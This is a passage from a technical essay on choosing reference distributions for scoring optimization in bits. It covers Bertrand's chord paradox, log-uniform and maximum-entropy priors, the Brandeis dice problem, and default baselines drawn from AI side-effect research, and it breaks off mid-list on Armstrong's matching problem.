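Jaynes's derivation may depend on the straws too. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the experiment could not independently confirm the derivation, because Jaynes had used the tossing of straws to decide what it means to move the circle. When a straw lies across two overlapping circles, it marks the same line in both, but the midpoint of the chord changes.

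Drory considers a thrower who uses darts, each with a straw that can turn around it. After each throw, the thrower turns the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If we move the circle, the midpoint stays where it is and the chord changes. Translation invariance now requires the density of midpoints to be uniform, so q = 2 and the probability of a long chord is 1/4.

The endpoint answer can also be derived from symmetry. Someone stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle and walks in the direction it points until they reach the edge. They then spin the needle again and draw the chord along its new direction. Two angles describe the result, so changing the scale or moving the circle before the first spin makes no difference. But we don't know which way the person was facing at either spin, and the two directions need not be related. The density must therefore stay the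 same when we rotate either angle separately, so both angles are uniform and the probability is 1/3.

A follower of Jaynes could correctly object that these are not the same symmetries. The needle argument uses two independent rotations, whereas Jaynes's observers differ by a single rotation, and moving a set of points isn't the same operation as moving a set of lines. But the problem still doesn't determine a unique answer, because Bertrand asked about a chord without specifying whether symmetry should apply to lines, midpoints or pairs of endpoints.

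Because many physicists had found the straws persuasive, Drory did his own experiment. He balanced a pointed stick upright on the edge of a circle and let it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of the resulting chords were long, a share of 0.339. The predicted share is 1/3, while a share of 1/2 would have meant about 180 long chords. The stick selects a chord as directly as a straw does, and it doesn't need to be infinitely long.

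Shackel makes a similar objection to Jaynes on philosophical grounds. The translation step compares chords that different circles cut from the same infinite line. Nothing in Bertrand's question links the chords of one circle to the chords of another, so in Shackel's view Jaynes solved a narrower problem about lines in the plane. Jaynes had also proposed that we presume a problem has a definite solution until someone proves otherwise, but this presumption can't help us choose among several procedures that each give one.

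The most recent reply to Shackel grants much of this. In *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014), Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi had divided the question into an "easy" problem of what is being tossed (a stick, two pebbles or one pebble) and a "hard" problem of what tossing it "at random" means. For the hard problem, they averaged over all ways of tossing the object. Shackel objected that such an average needs weights for the different ways of tossing, and that different weights give different results.

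Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, proves that this need not be so. If we cut the range of possible values into n pieces of equal length, and the weights don't change when we shuffle the pieces, then every piece has the same average probability. These n averages add up to 1, so each is 1/n. The average is therefore the uniform distribution for any such weights, and the answer for a tossed stick is 1/2.

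But he also proves that no distribution stays the same if we may stretch or shrink the pieces as we shuffle them. Shuffling equal pieces requires the uniform distribution. If the range runs from 0 to 2, we can then squeeze the half from 0 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 1/2 and stretch the other half over the rest. This puts probability 1/2 on the interval from 0 to 1/2, where the uniform distribution has 1/4. Indifference therefore always needs a notion of size from somewhere else, which in his account is the physical object. For a stick, the natural measure on the lines of the plane is the only one (up to a constant factor) that stays the same when we rotate and shift the plane, and Jaynes found the same measure. Sassoli de Bianchi considers it a matter of taste whether this solves the paradox or shows that Bertrand's question was incomplete.

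Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, reach a compatible result with a more abstract argument. They take the paradox to prove that relabelling the outcomes can change their probabilities even when each labelling has its own symmetric measure.

Without a notion of size, indifference constrains the distribution very little. In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2025) builds a formal logic in which the principle of indifference becomes an exact rule about exchanging names. Applied to Bertrand's chord, the rule requires only that the distribution stay the same under rotation. Every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent with that requirement, so the baker's cut could score any number of bits.

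Shackel has since turned from both strategies, and his own solution restricts the cases to which the principle of indifference applies. His book on the paradox, Shackel (2024), has a chapter called "Symmetry: the Forlorn Hope".

Drory still thinks Jaynes's method is useful when we know the procedure but not which variable should get equal weights, as with tossed straws. We can then work out the variable from the procedure's symmetries. For measuring optimization, the method can therefore turn a description of how chance operates into a reference distribution, but we need to have that description first.

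### Quantities with no natural scale

Many optimizers try to make a positive quantity small, such as a program's running time. Suppose nothing we know about the running time favours one unit over another. Let f be its probability density in seconds and g its density in another unit, where x seconds equal ax new units. A range of times has the same probability in either unit, so f(x) = a g(ax). By symmetry, g is the same function as f, so f(x) = a f(ax). Setting x = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density is proportional to 1/x.

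This is the log-uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to equal ranges of the logarithm, so a time between 1 and 2 seconds is as likely as one between 1,000 and 2,000 seconds.

The distribution also removes the disagreement about cubes. The logarithm of a cube's volume is three times the logarithm of its edge, so a distribution that is uniform in one is uniform in the other, and the score is the same whichever we use. The same is true of inversely related quantities, such as the wavelength and frequency of light. With either one, the painter who wanted blue now scores 1.33 bits and the one who wanted red scores 1.86.

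However, the area under 1/x is infinite both near zero and toward infinity, so the distribution needs a smallest value m and a largest value M. The probability of landing within a factor of 2 of the minimum is then 1/log₂(M/m), so the score is log₂(log₂(M/m)).

| Range | Log-uniform | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10⁶ | 4.3 bits | 19.9 bits |
| 1 to 10¹² | 5.3 bits | 39.9 bits |

Making the range a million times wider adds one bit to the log-uniform score and 20 bits to the other. Much of the trouble with the printer came from this dependence on the upper limit.

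The log-uniform score is more sensitive to the lower limit. Suppose we assume a range from 1 second to 10⁶ seconds and the program finishes in 2 seconds. The log-uniform score is 4.3 bits. If we reduce the lower limit to a thousandth of a second, the score falls to 1.4 bits, while the score under equal weights falls only from 19.9 to 18.9. The log-uniform distribution is therefore a good choice when we know the best possible value and are vague about the worst. It is a poor choice when we are vague about the best value, which is common, since people often don't know how fast a program could be. The limits are lengths, times or amounts with a definite size, so choosing them brings back the scale that the symmetry argument excluded. The eye sets the limits for visible light, but someone has to pick them for running times.

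Sometimes a problem has too many symmetries for one distribution to satisfy. Jaynes admitted that he did not know how to handle an example from Richard von Mises. A mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. A uniform distribution over the share of wine gives 1/2, and a uniform distribution over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. A cook who wanted strong wine and got exactly three-quarters would score 1 bit under the first distribution and 1.58 bits under the second. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can be invariant under all the transformations it allows.

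### Phase space and a gram of water

In physics, a notion of size can come from the laws of motion. Classical mechanics describes a system by the positions and momenta of all its particles, and the space of all such descriptions is called phase space. For a single particle on a line, with position x, momentum p and energy H(x, p), the equations of motion are

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x

As the states in a small patch of phase space evolve, the patch's area grows at the relative rate ∂/∂x(dx/dt) + ∂/∂p(dp/dt) = ∂²H/∂x∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂x = 0. The patch may stretch and bend, but its area stays the same. This is Liouville's theorem, and it holds for the phase-space volume of any number of particles, which physicists call the Liouville measure.

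A falling ball shows how symmetry selects a variable. Its momentum increases by the same amount every second, say by 1. Balls with momenta between 1 and 2 will have momenta between 2 and 3 a second later, a range of the same width. The squares of their momenta lie between 1 and 4 at first and between 4 and 9 a second later, which is a wider range. Equal weights on the momentum therefore work at all times, but equal weights on its square would have to change after a second.

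The laws of motion don't settle how to weight states with different energies against each other. An isolated system keeps its energy, so any weighting that depends only on the energy is also constant in time.

Suppose we weight all states of a gram of water equally by volume, up to the energy it has at 300 kelvin (27 °C), and someone who prefers colder water cools it by one kelvin. The water's thermodynamic entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the available volume, so an entropy loss of ΔS divides the volume by e^(ΔS/k), a reduction of ΔS/(k ln 2) bits. Cooling the gram by one kelvin removes 4.18 joules of heat, which, divided by the temperature, gives an entropy loss of about 0.014 joules per kelvin. Each bit corresponds to 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, so the score is about 1.5 × 10²¹ bits.

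The royal flush scored 19.3 bits. For someone who wants cold water, a glass cooling on a windowsill without anyone's help would score more than every human achievement measured on a deck of cards or a chessboard. Someone who wants hot water and heats it by a kelvin scores almost nothing, because nearly all the volume lies at the hot end of whatever range we allow. The score also depends on the upper limit of that range. If we allow energies up to those at 301 kelvin, water that stays at 300 kelvin scores 1.5 × 10²¹ bits for anyone who wants it cold.

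Still, the number corresponds to something real. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, treats optimization as the narrowing of a wide range of starting states to a small range of final ones. Because the laws of physics are reversible, no process can do this to the world as a whole. An agent that narrows the range of states of one system must compensate by releasing waste heat into the surroundings, by measuring the system and filling its own memory with the results, or by using up information it already shares with the system.

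At 300 kelvin, each bit requires at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of waste heat, so the 1.5 × 10²¹ bits for the gram of water require about 4.2 joules, which equals the heat that left the water. An agent that relied on measurement alone and had a gigabyte of empty memory could cool the water by only about five trillionths of a kelvin. The score therefore correctly measures how much disorder someone has to move elsewhere.

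It is a defect if the score is meant to measure how unlikely the result was without an optimizer. The calculation leaves out the surroundings, and on a cool evening the probability that the water cools by a kelvin is close to 1, which would make the score close to 0. The problem is even clearer in chess. If we fix the total energy of a closed room containing a wooden chess set and weight the states by volume, nearly all of the volume belongs to states in which the wood has burned. If a burnt chess set ranks below a lost game, then losing scores an enormous number of bits, and winning scores a few more.

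## Choosing the distribution by maximum entropy

Symmetry arguments work when we know nothing that distinguishes one outcome from another. Usually we know something, such as the average of a die's past rolls. The maximum-entropy method then takes as its reference the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what we know.

### Entropy and relative entropy

If an outcome has probability pᵢ, its improbability is −log₂ pᵢ bits. Entropy is the average of this number over all outcomes:

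H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A chess player wins half of her games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. A win has 1 bit of improbability and the other two results have 2 bits each, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The maximum for three outcomes is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, when all three are equally probable. If one result is certain, the entropy is zero.

Relative entropy measures how far a distribution p departs from another distribution m:

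D(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ)

The relative entropy of p with respect to m is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. With n outcomes and equal weights for m, it is log₂ n − H(p). For the chess player's results, this is 1.585 − 1.5 = 0.085 bits. Maximizing entropy therefore means choosing the distribution closest to equal weights that our knowledge permits, so the principle of indifference is built into the method.

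### Jaynes's principle

Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, argued that the distribution with the highest entropy is the least biased estimate possible given the available information, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". He wanted to show that physicists could reason well from incomplete information to obtain the usual formulas of statistical mechanics, which predict the behaviour of matter from averages over its particles.

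Maximum entropy can use only testable information. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, called information testable if, for any proposed distribution, we can determine whether the distribution agrees with it. For example, "the average is 4.5" is testable, but a report that Jones was very pleased by the suggestion that the number might exceed 100 is not.

Suppose all we know is that some quantity has the average F, where fᵢ is its value in outcome i. We want the probabilities with the highest entropy that add up to 1 and give this average. Lagrange's method for maximizing under constraints adds each constraint to the entropy, multiplied by an unknown constant (here α and λ), and sets the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero. With natural logarithms, which change the entropy only by a constant factor, this gives

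−ln pᵢ − 1 + α + λfᵢ = 0

The logarithm of each probability is therefore a constant plus λfᵢ, so

pᵢ = e^(λfᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(λfⱼ)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and we choose λ to make the average come out at F.

To check that this is a maximum, let q be any other distribution with the same average F. Since ln pᵢ = λfᵢ − ln Z, the average of −ln pᵢ is ln Z − λF under both p and q. The entropy of p therefore exceeds the entropy of q by the relative entropy D(q‖p), which is positive.

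If f is energy, this is the formula physicists use for a body at a fixed temperature. We get the same exponential form when we apply maximum entropy to an agent's policies.

### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes illustrated the principle with a puzzle now known as the Brandeis dice problem, which van Enk (2014) examines in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*. Someone has rolled a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, whereas a fair die averages 3.5. What probability should we give each face?

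Moving a little probability from face 2 to faces 1 and 3, half to each, changes neither the total nor the average, so at the maximum it must leave the entropy unchanged to first order. That requires p₂² = p₁p₃. The same holds for every three neighbouring faces, so each face's probability is a constant multiple of the one before. An average of 4.5 requires a multiple of about 1.449.

| Face | Probability | Bits if high is better | Same, fair die | Bits if low is better | Same, fair die |
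|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0 | 0 | 4.20 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 2.91 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 2.02 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.41 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.77 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 1.53 | 2.58 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants a high number and rolls a six scores 1.5 bits on this die, compared with 2.6 bits on a fair one. Knowing that the die is biased makes a six less impressive, and it makes a one more impressive for someone who wants a low number.

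The scores in the table are for a single roll of a die that is already biased. If a cheat filed the die to favour high numbers, the bias is the cheat's achievement. Suppose the cheat then makes 100 rolls that average 4.5. A fair die averages at least that much in about one in 650 million sets of 100 rolls, so the result scores about 29 bits against a fair die. It scores only about one bit against the distribution in the table, because we used the result as background knowledge when choosing that distribution.

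A constraint can also supply a distribution where equal weights cannot. On a printer with no limit on its digits, entropy has no upper limit unless we add a constraint. If we know that the average printed number is μ, a maximum-entropy distribution exists. It gives 0 a probability of 1/(1 + μ), and each further number is less probable by a constant factor. For μ = 1, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and printing 0 scores one bit. For μ equal to a million, printing 0 scores 19.9 bits. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, meets a related difficulty when he applies the principle to logic. A unique maximum-entropy function may not exist there, so he generalizes the principle from "maximum" to "maximal" entropy.

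### What the method predicts about frequencies

Jaynes connected maximum entropy to real dice by counting sequences of rolls. If M rolls produce m₁ ones, m₂ twos and so on, the number of sequences with those counts is M!/(m₁! m₂! … m₆!). For large M, the logarithm of this number divided by M approaches the entropy of the frequencies. Therefore, among all frequencies with the known average, the maximum-entropy frequencies are those that can arise from the most sequences.

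The advantage grows exponentially with the number of rolls. Consider a distribution that also averages 4.5 but rises in equal steps, from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six. Its entropy is 2.302 bits, compared with 2.328 for the distribution in the table. Because of this difference of 0.026 bits per roll, tens of millions of times as many sequences of 1,000 rolls have the frequencies in the table as have the equally spaced ones.

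Jaynes concluded that if our information includes every constraint operating in the experiment, the maximum-entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely. If they persistently fail to appear, some constraint is missing. He did not conclude that the die must produce these frequencies, because somebody else may know a further fact about it. Including that fact can lower the entropy of the resulting distribution but never raise it.

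Jaynes thought the method was most useful in this second case. By 1900 Willard Gibbs's version of statistical mechanics, which Jaynes reads as a maximum-entropy calculation, predicted the wrong heat capacities for real materials. The measured entropy was always below the predicted value. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, a central fact of quantum theory.

The missing constraint can also come from an optimizer. If a die keeps showing more sixes than the distribution predicts, a person may be interfering with it, or its weight may be uneven in a way that the average roll doesn't reveal. The frequencies alone don't show which explanation is right.

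### The case from axioms

The counting argument applies to repeated trials. In 1980 the American researchers John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered a justification that needs no trials. They asked what rules any reasonable method should obey when it takes a starting distribution m, accepts new information about averages, and returns a new distribution. They imposed four:

- The method should give a single answer.
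- The answer should not depend on the coordinates used to describe the outcomes.
- With separate information about two independent systems, it should not matter whether we treat the systems one at a time or together.
- With separate information about separate groups of outcomes, it should not matter whether we treat each group alone or all of them at once.

They argued that the only method that obeys all four is to choose the distribution with the smallest relative entropy to m. When m gives every outcome equal weight, this is the same as maximizing entropy.

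Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, pointed out that the axioms do not imply the result for discrete outcomes. They repaired the proof by adding an axiom that the starting distribution should not change if the new information already agrees with it. For example, if we start by assuming a die is fair and then learn that its rolls average 3.5, we should go on treating it as fair.

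The rule about independent systems has drawn the most criticism. Suppose we know that each of two dice averages 4.5 and nothing about how they are related. Shore and Johnson's mathematics then requires us to treat the dice as independent. A critic can reply that considering the dice separately or together should make no difference if we know they are independent, but that having no information about a connection is weaker than knowing there is none. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1997), the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink examined the uniqueness claims and held that the reasonable part of the axioms leaves a family of entropies. Jizba and Korbel likewise found in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) that the axioms admit a considerably wider class than people had thought.

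One member of the family is highest when the sum of the squared probabilities is lowest. For the die that averages 4.5, maximizing it gives probabilities that rise in equal steps from one to six, and a six then scores 1.69 bits instead of 1.53. The difference is small for one die, but giving up the rule also affects how scores combine. Maximizing ordinary entropy makes two systems independent, so their scores can add, whenever our information concerns each one separately, whereas the alternatives do not guarantee this.

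### The conflict with conditioning

The rule in probability theory for using new information is to condition on it by Bayes' theorem. The philosophers Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that maximum entropy conflicts with this rule. *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (Friedman 1973) restates the argument for the energy states of a physical system, but a spinner with three sectors marked 1, 2 and 3 is enough to illustrate it.

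Before we know anything about the spinner, maximum entropy gives each sector a probability of 1/3. Now suppose we are about to learn its average. If the average is 2.5, the probability of a 2 falls to 0.268. If it is 2.1, the probability falls to 0.331, and averages below 2 have the same effect by symmetry. The probability of a 2 therefore falls whatever average we learn, unless the average is exactly 2, when it stays at 1/3.

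For a Bayesian this is incoherent. Our present probability must equal the average of the probabilities we expect to hold after learning, weighted by how likely we think each report is. But 1/3 can't be an average of numbers that are all below 1/3, so the two assignments are consistent only if we are certain in advance that the reported average will be exactly 2. Complete ignorance is supposed to exclude such certainty. The scores are incoherent too, because if we know that the report can raise a score but not lower it, we should have raised it already. Someone who wants a 2 and gets it scores 1.58 bits before the report and at least 1.58 after it, with 1.90 if the average turns out to be 2.5.

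Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that there is no inconsistency, because "The expected value is 2" and "I have no reason to choose one value over another" mean the same thing and so lead to the same distribution. Friedman answered that they are equivalent only if we already accept the principle in dispute, since the first is information about the spinner and the second is an admission that we have none. The physicists Gage and Hestenes observed that equal probabilities imply an expected value of 2. Friedman agreed, but having 2 as one's best estimate of the average is different from being sure that the average is 2.

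He also tried a weaker reading, in which we learn only that the average lies between two limits. If the limits include 2, the method returns equal probabilities. If they don't, it returns the probabilities it would give if the average equalled the limit nearest to 2. The same conflict arises unless we are certain that the limits will include 2.

Defenders of maximum entropy have a better reply: the average of many rolls is not a fact about one roll, so conditioning on it requires probabilities for whole sequences of rolls. Suppose we give equal probability to every sequence of 100 die rolls and then learn that the rolls averaged 4.5. A roll picked at random from those 100 now has almost exactly the probabilities in the table. On this reading, maximum entropy is conditioning applied to sequences of rolls instead of single rolls.

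The reply has two drawbacks. Equal weights on sequences mean that we were practically sure of an average near 3.5, which is the certainty Friedman found in the argument. They also make the rolls independent, so after 100 high rolls, the probability of a six on roll 101 is still 1/6. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* makes this point with coin flips, and Friedman notes that in reality a long run of results favouring some states leads us to expect more of the same. In 1986, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that maximum entropy agrees with conditioning for simple facts, such as "the roll was even", but that no prior that ignores the order of the rolls will produce the maximum-entropy probabilities as predictions for the next roll.

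This matters for scoring because we usually want a reference distribution for an event that hasn't yet entered the data. The alternative is to start with probabilities for different possible dice and condition on the average. Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, did this and reported answers that differ radically from the maximum-entropy one and are much more probable. The size of the gap depends on the prior. If every possible set of six face probabilities is equally likely at the start, the sets with an average roll of 4.5 give the six a mean probability of 0.342. A six then scores 1.55 bits, only slightly more than the 1.53 it scores under maximum entropy.

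### The choice of variable returns

Continuous outcomes cause a larger difference. The natural extension of entropy replaces the sum with an integral, −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx, but its value depends on the variable we use to describe the outcomes. If we use y instead of x, the entropy changes by the average of log₂ |dy/dx|. Going from centimetres to millimetres adds 3.3 bits to every distribution, so the same one still has the highest entropy. Going from a length to its cube adds different amounts to different distributions, so a different one has the highest entropy. If we know only the range, maximum entropy gives a uniform distribution over whichever variable we use, so the cube factory's disagreement remains.

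Knowing an average doesn't remove the dependence on parametrization. Suppose a nozzle sprays droplets with an average diameter of 1 millimetre, and an engineer wants fine droplets. With that average fixed, maximizing the entropy of the diameter x, in millimetres, gives x the density e⁻ˣ. Maximizing the entropy of the surface area instead gives x the density 4x e⁻²ˣ, and maximizing the entropy of the volume gives a density proportional to x² e⁻³ˣ.

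| Droplet diameter | Entropy of diameter | Entropy of area | Entropy of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 1.35 bits | 1.92 bits | 2.39 bits |
| 0.1 mm | 3.39 bits | 5.83 bits | 8.12 bits |

Jaynes held that the integral was the wrong formula, since nobody had derived it. He went back to the discrete case, where the principle works, and imagined a large number of separate points packed along the line. The points may be denser in some places than in others, and m(x) describes their density. As the number of points grows, the discrete entropy (apart from a term that is the same for every distribution) approaches

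−∫ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/m(x)) dx

which is minus the relative entropy of p to m. If we change the variable, p and m change by the same factor, their ratio stays the same, and so does the result. With a known average, the solution is p(x) = m(x) e^(λf(x)) / Z, the earlier formula with m in front.

Engineers who agree on m will now agree on the score, whether they calculate with diameters or volumes. But the score still depends on m. The 0.5-millimetre droplet scores 1.35 bits if m is constant in diameter and 2.39 bits if m is constant in volume. If we know only the range, there is no λ and the solution is m itself, scaled to a total of 1. Jaynes noted that, apart from a constant factor, m is the distribution for complete ignorance, so the old problem of finding that distribution remains.

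Jaynes hoped to derive the reference measure m from transformation groups. For droplets of size x, if no unit of length is special, symmetry makes m proportional to 1/x. But the density (1/x)e^(λx) has an infinite area near zero whatever λ is, so someone still has to choose a minimum droplet size. The method gives no m for problems with too many symmetries, such as the mixture of water and wine.

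With discrete outcomes we make the same choice implicitly, because ordinary entropy gives every listed outcome the same m. Suppose a chess player averages half a point per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. If we list win, draw and loss, maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/3, and a win scores 1.58 bits. If we list three kinds of loss, a win has a probability of 0.388 and scores 1.37 bits. Without the known average, splitting the losses raised the score for a win to 2.32 bits. Here it lowers the score, because making losses more probable means wins must also be more probable to keep the average at half a point. The list stops affecting the score only when we know the probability of a win outright.

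A strong optimizer is often pictured as something that reliably hits a narrow target. Whether a target is narrow depends on how we measure the space around it, and entropy can't settle that for continuous outcomes. The entropy integral depends on the coordinate system and relative entropy depends on m, so we make the choice that decides the score before we compute any entropy.

### The crater and the rocket

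The method also requires choosing which facts count as known. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, recommends maximum entropy when knowledge is partial and illustrates this choice with two examples on an imaginary foggy planet.

In one example, space probes land all over the planet and roll to the bottoms of craters that nobody could see from above. Altair ranks lower positions as better, so the crater counts as an optimizer. Someone who sees only a round planet expects a probe to stay roughly where it lands, but someone who knows about the crater expects it to roll to the bottom. Suppose a probe lands somewhere in a crater one kilometre in radius and ends up within ten metres of the lowest point. If we give equal weight to every part of the crater's area, the probability of ending up that close is 1/10,000, for a score of 13.3 bits. If we include the slope in what we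 know, the score is close to zero.

The other example is a rocket that carries samples back to Earth. Altair gives three reference distributions for it, each assuming more than the last:

- With total ignorance, the samples could be anywhere in a volume of space that contains both planets.
- If we know how much energy the fuel will release, we can give equal weight to all outcomes that release that much.
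- If we also know where the rocket starts, we can give equal weight to all orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch point.

The score depends heavily on what we assume about the rocket. Suppose Earth is 200 million kilometres away. If the rocket could end up anywhere within 210 million kilometres of the launch site, hitting Earth scores about 45 bits, because Earth fills so little of that volume. If the rocket's energy limits the distance travelled to between 190 and 210 million kilometres, the score is about 43 bits. If we ignore gravity and let the rocket fly in a straight line in a random direction, it hits Earth about once in four billion tries, which is 32 bits. If we know that the rocket has a working guidance system set for Earth, the score is nearly zero.

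Altair accepts that there is not always an objective answer and that the score depends on what one wants to measure against. He also says that the more you assume you know, the less surprising an optimizing outcome will be. This is true of the rocket's three distributions, but knowledge raises the score when it makes the target less probable. Learning that a die averages 4.5, for example, raises the score for rolling a one from 2.58 to 4.20 bits, and learning that half of the rocket's fuel had leaked away would make its arrival on Earth more surprising.

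Maximum entropy has no rule for when to stop adding facts. If we include too few, we attribute to the optimizer effects that gravity or the fuel would have produced anyway. If we include the slope of the crater or the guidance system of the rocket, we have put the optimizer into the reference distribution, and there is no optimization left to measure. The reference distribution should include the facts that would still hold without the optimizer, and identifying them requires knowing what would have happened in its absence.

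## The default distribution: what would happen without the optimizer

A default distribution gives each outcome the probability it would have if the optimizer were absent or did nothing. It is a forecast, so it rests on the same kinds of evidence as other forecasts. Suppose untended gardens fill with weeds in 99 summers out of 100. A gardener who keeps a garden free of weeds for a summer then scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the score as the improbability of a result in the absence of optimization, which is most naturally read as its improbability under the default distribution.

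### What a forecast gains

In the cube factory, the 1 cm cube scored 1, 2 or 3 bits because equal weights on edge length, face area and volume are three different distributions. Suppose the machine keeps running when the machinist is away, and 30% of the cubes it makes then have an edge of 1 cm or less. The target has a probability of 0.3 and the score is 1.74 bits, whether we measure edge length, face area or volume.

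A change of variable alters the density but not the probabilities. Suppose the unattended machine makes cubes whose edge lengths x are uniformly distributed from 0 to 2 cm, so the density of x is 1/2 per centimetre. The density of the volume y = x³ is then 1/2 divided by dy/dx = 3x², which gives 1/(6x²), or 1/(6y^(2/3)). The area under this curve from 0 to 1 is 1/2, which is also the probability that an edge is at most 1 cm long. A uniform distribution over volume would be a different forecast, in which seven cubes out of eight have edges longer than 1 cm. Letting the machine run and measuring the cubes would show which forecast is better.

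The way we list outcomes also stops mattering. If a stand-in for the chess player would win one game in four, a win scores 2 bits no matter how many kinds of loss we list.

An agent measured against a default distribution also gets no credit for what would have happened anyway. A commenter on LessWrong imagined an agent that prefers the laws of physics to keep holding, with a huge number of worse outcomes in which they break in different ways. If there are a trillion such outcomes and all are weighted equally, a stone with this preference would score about 40 bits. Against a default distribution it would score zero, because in any sensible forecast the laws hold with or without the stone.

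Nobody has to choose a variable any more, but somebody has to decide what the world without the optimizer contains.

### Four readings of "without the optimizer"

Suppose a self-driving car takes a passenger to work in half an hour, and the passenger prefers shorter trips. The default distribution could describe what would happen if the car were absent, did nothing or acted at random, or it could describe an observer's beliefs before the car set off. The probabilities in this table are invented but plausible.

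| Default | What happens | Probability of a trip at least as short | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The passenger takes a bus | 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| Null action | The car's computer sends no commands | 1 in a million | 19.9 |
| Random action | Chance turns the wheel and presses the pedals | 1 in a billion | 29.9 |
| Observer's beliefs | The passenger trusts the car to be on time | 9 in 10 | 0.15 |

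All four scores are independent of parametrization, and they range from almost zero to 30 bits. Formal work often leaves the choice of default open. *Optimisation Measures*, a 2023 LessWrong post, allows the default to describe either the time before anyone optimizes or a counterfactual world where nobody does.

The score depends on what would have happened without the car. If the passenger would have taken a taxi, and the taxi would have been as fast nine times out of ten, the score is 0.15 bits instead of 3.3. If the passenger would have stayed at home, there would have been no trip, and the score is infinite.

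The null action has received most attention in research on the side effects of AI systems, where designers penalize a system for changing the world and so need a version of the world to compare with. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but will probably cause a crash if the system is driving on a highway. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests that following the road would be a better default for a car, but concedes that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general. If a car that merely followed the road would arrive as quickly one time in eight, our car scores 3 bits instead of 19.9, because staying on the road no longer adds to its score.

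Doing nothing also differs from being absent, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings, as Lindner and colleagues note. Suppose half of the houses without a dog get through a year without a burglary, and nine in ten houses with a dog do, even if the dog sleeps every night. A year without a burglary scores 1 bit for the dog if the default is a house without a dog, and 0.15 bits if the default is a house with a sleeping dog.

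The score depends on the set of actions being sampled if the default is random action, and on how much the observer knows if the default is an observer's beliefs. For example, a passenger who has never heard of self-driving cars would assign the car far more bits of optimization than one who takes it every morning.

### When the counterfactual begins

Defining the default also requires choosing when the default world diverges from the real one. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) distinguishes three baselines: the state of the world when the agent started, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, and the world as it will be if the agent does nothing from now on.

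The starting state is of little use as a baseline for scoring. It puts all the probability on one state, so every result scores either zero, if the starting state was at least as good, or infinity, if it was worse. The two other baselines can both give ordinary distributions, but with different scores. Suppose a club player taking over from a chess master would win one game in eight from the first move, and three in four from move 30. If the master wins, the score is 3 bits against the first baseline and 0.42 bits against the second.

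The first 30 moves raised the default probability of a win from 1/8 to 3/4, a factor of 6, or log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Adding the remaining 0.42 bits gives the total of 3 bits. For a fixed target, such as winning, the bits gained in successive stretches always add up to the total if the same default takes over at every point. Some of the 2.58 bits may come from the opponent's mistakes, which also raise the probability of a win.

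In a simulated world, one can compute the default directly. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which studies side effects, does this by copying the initial state and running the copy forward without any actions by the agent. If the environment is random or chaotic, the runs end differently, so the whole collection of end states serves as the baseline. The paper adds that "every baseline has its disadvantage", and a disadvantage of this one is the computation the simulations require.

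The number of default runs needed to measure bits of optimization grows quickly with the score. If none of 1,000 runs does as well as the agent, we can be 95% confident that the default probability of doing so is below about 3 in 1,000, and therefore that the agent scores at least about 8.4 bits. To confirm a score of 40 bits by counting, we would need about a trillion runs. For higher scores, we have to calculate the probability from a theory of how the world works.

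### Armstrong's matching problem

Suppose we have settled what the default world contains. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2012 that we may still be unable to compare it with the real one. He began with a system that brings about the second best of eight equally likely outcomes and asked what "equally likely" meant. It had to mean that the eight outcomes would be equally likely if the system did not exist, and this led to trouble:

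1. An outcome is a final state of the whole world, so it includes whether the system exists.
2. The default distribution covers only worlds in which the system does not exist.
3. The outcome that the system brings about is a world in which it does exist.
4. To find out how improbable that outcome was by default, we must therefore match it with a world that is the same apart from the system.
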